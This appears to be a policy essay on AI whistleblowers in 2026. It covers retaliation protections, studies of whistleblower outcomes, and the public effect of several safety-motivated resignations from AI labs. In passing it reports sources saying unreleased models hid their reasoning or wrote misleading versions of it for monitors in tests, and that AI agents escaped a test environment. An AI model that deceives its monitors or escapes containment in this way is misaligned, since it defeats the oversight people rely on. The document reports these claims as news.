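Federal trade secret law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected violation of the law. The immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that are legal. Congress could extend it to those reports without letting anyone publish trade secrets.

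### Proving retaliation

Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive who was dismissed by OpenAI in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to the issues she had raised and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues treat the dismissal as part of a pattern of pressure on insiders but acknowledge that retaliation would be almost impossible to prove.

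The timing of the dismissal suggests retaliation but does not prove it. An executive responsible for safety may object to something every month, so a dismissal for any reason is likely to come soon after an objection. But a company that wants to punish a critic has a strong motive to give another explanation, and it holds most of the records.

SB 53 and the federal bill are meant to correct this imbalance. The employee has to show only that her report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company then has to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Gitau and colleagues would go further by copying another California law, which presumes retaliation if the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report. That would help employees whose bosses leave no written evidence. It could also help someone who expects to lose her job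 for misconduct and files a report first, although the company could still rebut the presumption.

Even an employee who wins her case may not recover what she lost. Suppose she earned $557,000 a year, half of it in shares, and wins a year after her dismissal. If the court decides that back pay means only salary, double back pay comes to $557,000, which equals her salary plus her shares at their original price. But if the share price rose fivefold during the year, the shares alone would have been worth about $1.4 million. She might recover some of the difference as damages, but Gitau and colleagues say the law on unvested shares is unsettled, and they want the bill to include shares explicitly.

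A court award also comes too late for someone whose visa has expired. Gitau and colleagues propose that the government let her stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending. The federal bill has no such provision, and it does not expressly provide for a court order to keep her in her job during the case. SB 53 allows such orders and requires judges to consider whether a dismissal might deter other covered employees from speaking out. An employee who obtained an order could keep her salary and, if her contract allowed it, continue to vest.

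## What resignations and disclosures have achieved

People who resign or disclose what they know may lose their income, their visa or their access to new models, and they would want to know whether doing so reduces the danger. Researchers have learned more about what happens to whistleblowers than about what happens to the dangers they report.

### What happens to whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Fraud and safety violations were the most common. Beri and Baker usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields.

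| Finding | Share of the 30 whistleblowers |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Worked for the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered damage to their careers | 43–57% |
| Benefited in their careers | 17–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

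Where the table gives a range, the lower figure counts only the cases in which Beri and Baker found clear evidence, and the upper figure adds the unclear ones. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last to an outsider. Most insiders reported while they still had their jobs, and at least two-thirds of the whole sample reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it.

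Beri and Baker's sample contains only well-known, successful cases. It leaves out people whose reports changed nothing and people who saw wrongdoing and said nothing, so it can't show how often reporting works. It probably also contains too few anonymous whistleblowers, since a case is more likely to become famous if the public knows who spoke. It is harder to judge whether the sample overstates how common moral motives are. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to correct for people flattering themselves, but someone with an obviously selfish motive may be less likely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers.

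*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, a larger share than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, resigned under pressure or lost responsibilities.

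Most people who see ordinary misconduct at work report it. In the Ethics Resource Center's 2013 survey of American employees, 41% had observed misconduct in the previous year. Of those, 63% had reported it, and 21% of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation. Much of this misconduct was minor, and employees usually told a supervisor. Retaliation was about three times as common in Beri and Baker's cases and about four times as common among employees who exposed major frauds. Someone who has read only about famous whistleblowers will therefore overestimate the risk of an ordinary complaint.

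Money seems to encourage reports. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds they studied in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Beri and Baker want an AI whistleblower office to pay rewards too. They also want it to have enough staff, because the Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and made awards to only 47 people. Awards can come years after a tip and only cases with large penalties qualify, so these figures don't give a success rate, but an office with too few investigators could easily miss a serious warning.

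### Revealing a fact and making a forecast

These studies mostly concern people who revealed something that had already happened. Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in May 2021. She gave them to the Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress, and the Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on them that September. According to one slide, Facebook's researchers had found that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook could not deny that its researchers had written the slide, but it replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems.

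Two weeks after the first article, Facebook paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children. In November 2021 a group of state attorneys general began investigating the company, and dozens of states sued in 2023. The attorneys general cited the reports about Facebook's internal research as a reason for investigating, so we can credit Haugen with part of what followed. She had less effect on federal law. A bill to protect children online passed the Senate in 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

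Coxon published no documents when he resigned, and several journalists criticised him for it. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wanted screenshots, emails or examples of executives ignoring a warning. She quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and thought this would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed no private information about what they were doing.

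Krietzberg is right that Coxon made a forecast, not a disclosure. An investigator can find out whether a company hid a test result, and a court can punish the company if it did, but nobody can check in 2026 whether AI will kill everyone by 2030. People can only judge the forecaster by his arguments, expertise and motives, and by whether others in his position agree. Forlini sees one advantage in Coxon's vagueness, since other researchers may find it easier to speak if nobody expects them to bring proof.

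Coxon may have had a fact to disclose. On 13 November he pointed to a chart from Anthropic's investor presentation as an important factor in his decision to leave. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) explains that the chart shows the company's "compute multiplier" for pretraining since July 2024. A multiplier of 4 means the company can train the same model with a quarter of the computing power. The chart has a logarithmic scale, so steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line. Coxon said the line showed "superexponential" progress, meaning that the growth rate was itself rising.

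But the chart's vertical axis has no numbers, and a footnote describes the points as approximate and only illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT thought the footnote left the chart with no real information, while a former Anthropic employee called it standard legal wording. Coxon said he wished he could discuss the absolute figures but would not break his confidentiality agreement. Publishing them might have given his critics the kind of evidence they wanted, but it would also have revealed to competitors how efficiently Anthropic trains its models.

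Other insiders have since made more specific claims. On 24 November Axios reported that more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI had described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some of the models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and some wanted all training of new models to stop.

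An evaluator with access to the models could check much of this, since it concerns tests that the companies have already run. For now, outsiders have to trust Axios, because the sources are anonymous. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead. In the remarks Axios quotes, neither spokesperson denied what the sources said about the tests.

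### Four departures from AI companies

Hinton, Leike, Sharma and Coxon left AI companies and warned the public about safety. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares how far their warnings spread.

| Departure | Reach | Political response | What the company did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | News coverage around the world | Hard to separate from the reaction to ChatGPT | No known change |
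| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million views | A letter from five senators in July | Dissolved his team and set up a safety committee |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million views in 48 hours | Little | Dropped a promise to pause on its own |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 100 million views within days | Calls for action from dozens of members of Congress | Delayed a training run and moved staff to safety work |

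Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said Google had acted responsibly and did not ask it to change. Later that month he joined the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in signing a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety that November. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and thousands of people had already signed a letter asking for a pause, so governments had reasons to act besides his resignation. Leaving may have mattered more for what it allowed him to do later. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists him among the speakers at a meeting for senators more than three years after he resigned.

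Leike wrote in a post that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The company had promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time of the promise, but it dissolved the team within days of his departure. Eleven days after his post, OpenAI's board announced a new safety committee, with Sam Altman as a member, and said that the company had begun training its next major model. In July five senators asked Altman whether he would keep the promise about computing power. Leike helped make safety at OpenAI a public issue, as did Ilya Sutskever's resignation the same week and Vox's reports on the company's exit agreements. Leike went to work on safety at Anthropic.

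Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises as well as AI. Later that month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause development of more capable models under certain conditions. It is implausible that Sharma's resignation caused Anthropic to weaken its policy, so the order of events alone is not enough reason to credit Leike's resignation with OpenAI's safety committee.

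All four are famous, so this list has the same bias as Beri and Baker's sample. A longer list would include people such as Robinson, whose criticism of OpenAI's culture drew much less attention than Coxon's post, and many others who left without explaining why.

### Why Coxon reached so many more people

Leike complained mainly about one company's priorities, while Coxon told readers that the people building AI thought it could kill them by the end of the decade. Lichtenberg calls their posts nearly identical, but Coxon's message is much easier to understand and much more frightening.

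Public opinion had also changed. In 2024 few Americans were campaigning against AI companies. Opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma left, and by September 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought building them rapidly was not a good thing. People worried about their electricity bills are not necessarily worried about extinction, but they may be more willing to believe that AI companies are reckless. The Hugging Face attack in July had also given people a real example of AI agents escaping from a test. Forlini mentions both explanations and adds that Coxon gave interviews on the day he posted.

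Small differences in how willingly people share a post can lead to huge differences in its reach. Suppose that 100,000 people see a post directly, their shares bring it to *R* times as many new people, and those people's shares bring it to *R* times as many again. If *R* is less than 1:

Total audience = 100,000 × (1 + *R* + *R*² + …) = 100,000 / (1 − *R*)

| *R* | Total audience |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 million |
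| 0.98 | 5 million |
| 0.999 | 100 million |

People in the bottom row pass the post on only 11% more readily than those in the top row, yet it reaches a hundred times as many people. Real posts do not spread so neatly, and one person can account for more than one view. Still, several modest advantages could have been enough to produce the gap between Coxon and Sharma, without anything about Coxon being a hundred times more persuasive.

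Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread true or false warnings, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was more likely than Hinton to be right.

### The political response to Coxon

Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's post. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. But Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed little urgency, and the House planned to meet for only four more days before the November elections.

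Some politicians thought the warning was a reason to trust Coxon less. One senior Democrat told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, made a similar argument to Forlini's, but also said that the companies must own their risks (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

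Coxon and other former insiders then testified at public hearings. Daniel Kokotajlo appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, and Coxon spoke to the New York City Council on 5 October at the invitation of its speaker, Julie Menin. Coxon now thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control to AI. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them.

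Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, told the council that it did not matter whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable" (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). A legislator can now hold the company to that answer. Less than a month earlier, Hubinger had put the risk of extinction above 10%.

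One bill before the council would give whistleblowers who report a violation by an AI company part of any fine the city recovers. Coxon would have received nothing under it, because he reported no violation.

By December Congress had not settled on a response. Lau and colleagues describe a new House AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members from both parties, and plans to revise a bill to require companies to disclose and audit their work on self-improving AI. Democratic leaders had not decided whether to create a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one because they wanted to keep their own powers.

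Coxon clearly caused part of this response. Menin invited him personally, and many members of Congress called for action in reply to his post. The rest is harder to attribute. Four days before he resigned, state lawmakers had urged the companies to cooperate on slowing down. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, but the question did not separate fears about the technology from anger about the buildings and electricity prices.

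### What changed at Anthropic

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, he also said the company is moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related projects and plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop a more powerful one.

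The Axios sources can't have caused the delay, though they may have affected when and how Amodei announced it. He announced it six days after the Axios report on unreleased models, but the company had already told investors about the delay on 26 October, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out.

Coxon's resignation came early enough to have influenced the decision to delay. Four days later, Amodei published his first essay calling on the industry to slow down. But the July letter had already asked for ways to slow AI development, and the summer's break-ins had exposed weaknesses in the companies' security. Amodei said that no particular incident or concern prompted the delay. The investor document said it was to protect the model from theft, whereas Coxon had mainly objected to racing towards superintelligence.

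Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders cannot verify the pause, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training begins. The blog accepts that the company probably did delay something, since a false statement to investors would be legally risky. Anthropic alone will decide when its security and alignment are good enough to continue.

The delay is small compared with how much the company has sped up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, the outside evaluator, estimates Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if Anthropic had stopped all work for six weeks of the year, the other 46 weeks would have produced about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

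In The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), Coxon says that Anthropic should refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement at all, but the company has not done this either. Amodei still considers a stop or pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely.

### People who leave and people who stay

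Coxon's departure probably did little to slow Anthropic's research directly. He had been there for four months, and a former colleague at OpenAI described him as a "normal researcher", according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. Almost all his influence came from what he said. In the rule for deciding whether to stay, the harm he prevented by no longer doing the work, (1 − *r*)*c*, was small, but the further effect of leaving in public, *v*, may have been large. A silent exit like Rotblat's has only the direct effect.

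Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic gave Coxon's warning much of its force, because they could confirm what people inside the company believed. Axios wrote that the warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger backed it. Marks also agreed, and Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Without their support, the company could have dismissed him as a junior employee who had only just joined.

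Employees had already achieved something by speaking publicly without resigning. More than 1,100 signed the July letter on its first day, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. But the public paid far more attention in September, after Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares and Hubinger had stated a number. A resignation is evidence of sincere belief because the person gives something up, and support from current staff shows that others share the belief. The two together seem more persuasive than either alone, though we have only one clear example, and it came when the public was already alarmed.

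People who have left can also repeat what current employees say. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) quoted a public statement on AI risk by Dan Selsam, a capabilities researcher at OpenAI. Anonymous staff are harder to quote this way. After the Axios report on unreleased models, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

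Earlier departures may make later ones easier, an effect that a count of views and new laws would miss. Coxon told his managers at Anthropic about his concerns and considered moving to safety work, but concluded that even this would make him "complicit in the race". Before he resigned, he met Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI two years earlier, and Kokotajlo told him that quitting was the right decision.

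People who resign publicly invite scrutiny of their own conduct. In November Coxon called his remaining OpenAI shares "blood money" and then said he was keeping them because "I like money, bro". After people ridiculed him online, he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations. His view of the danger had not changed, but the episode gave critics an easy way to avoid discussing that view.

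Some people see their old workplace differently after they leave. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led a research infrastructure team before he quit in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says he had doubts while he worked there but did not recognise the extent of his "motivated reasoning" until he left. In his view, Anthropic justifies pushing ahead by distrusting its competitors, so its staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of them, since trusting OpenAI more would make their own work harder to defend.

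People who leave and people who stay both have a reason to justify their choice, so Zarkesh's new view isn't automatically the more accurate one. His letter is still more useful than a general accusation of bad faith, because he believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and credits the company for the training delay and for letting in outside evaluators. He also identifies a belief that his former colleagues could test. OpenAI had recently published figures on how well its models predict text, which companies usually guard closely, and proposed using this measure to help limit the pace of development. Zarkesh took the publication as a sign of good faith, though he acknowledged that OpenAI might expect to benefit from such a limit.
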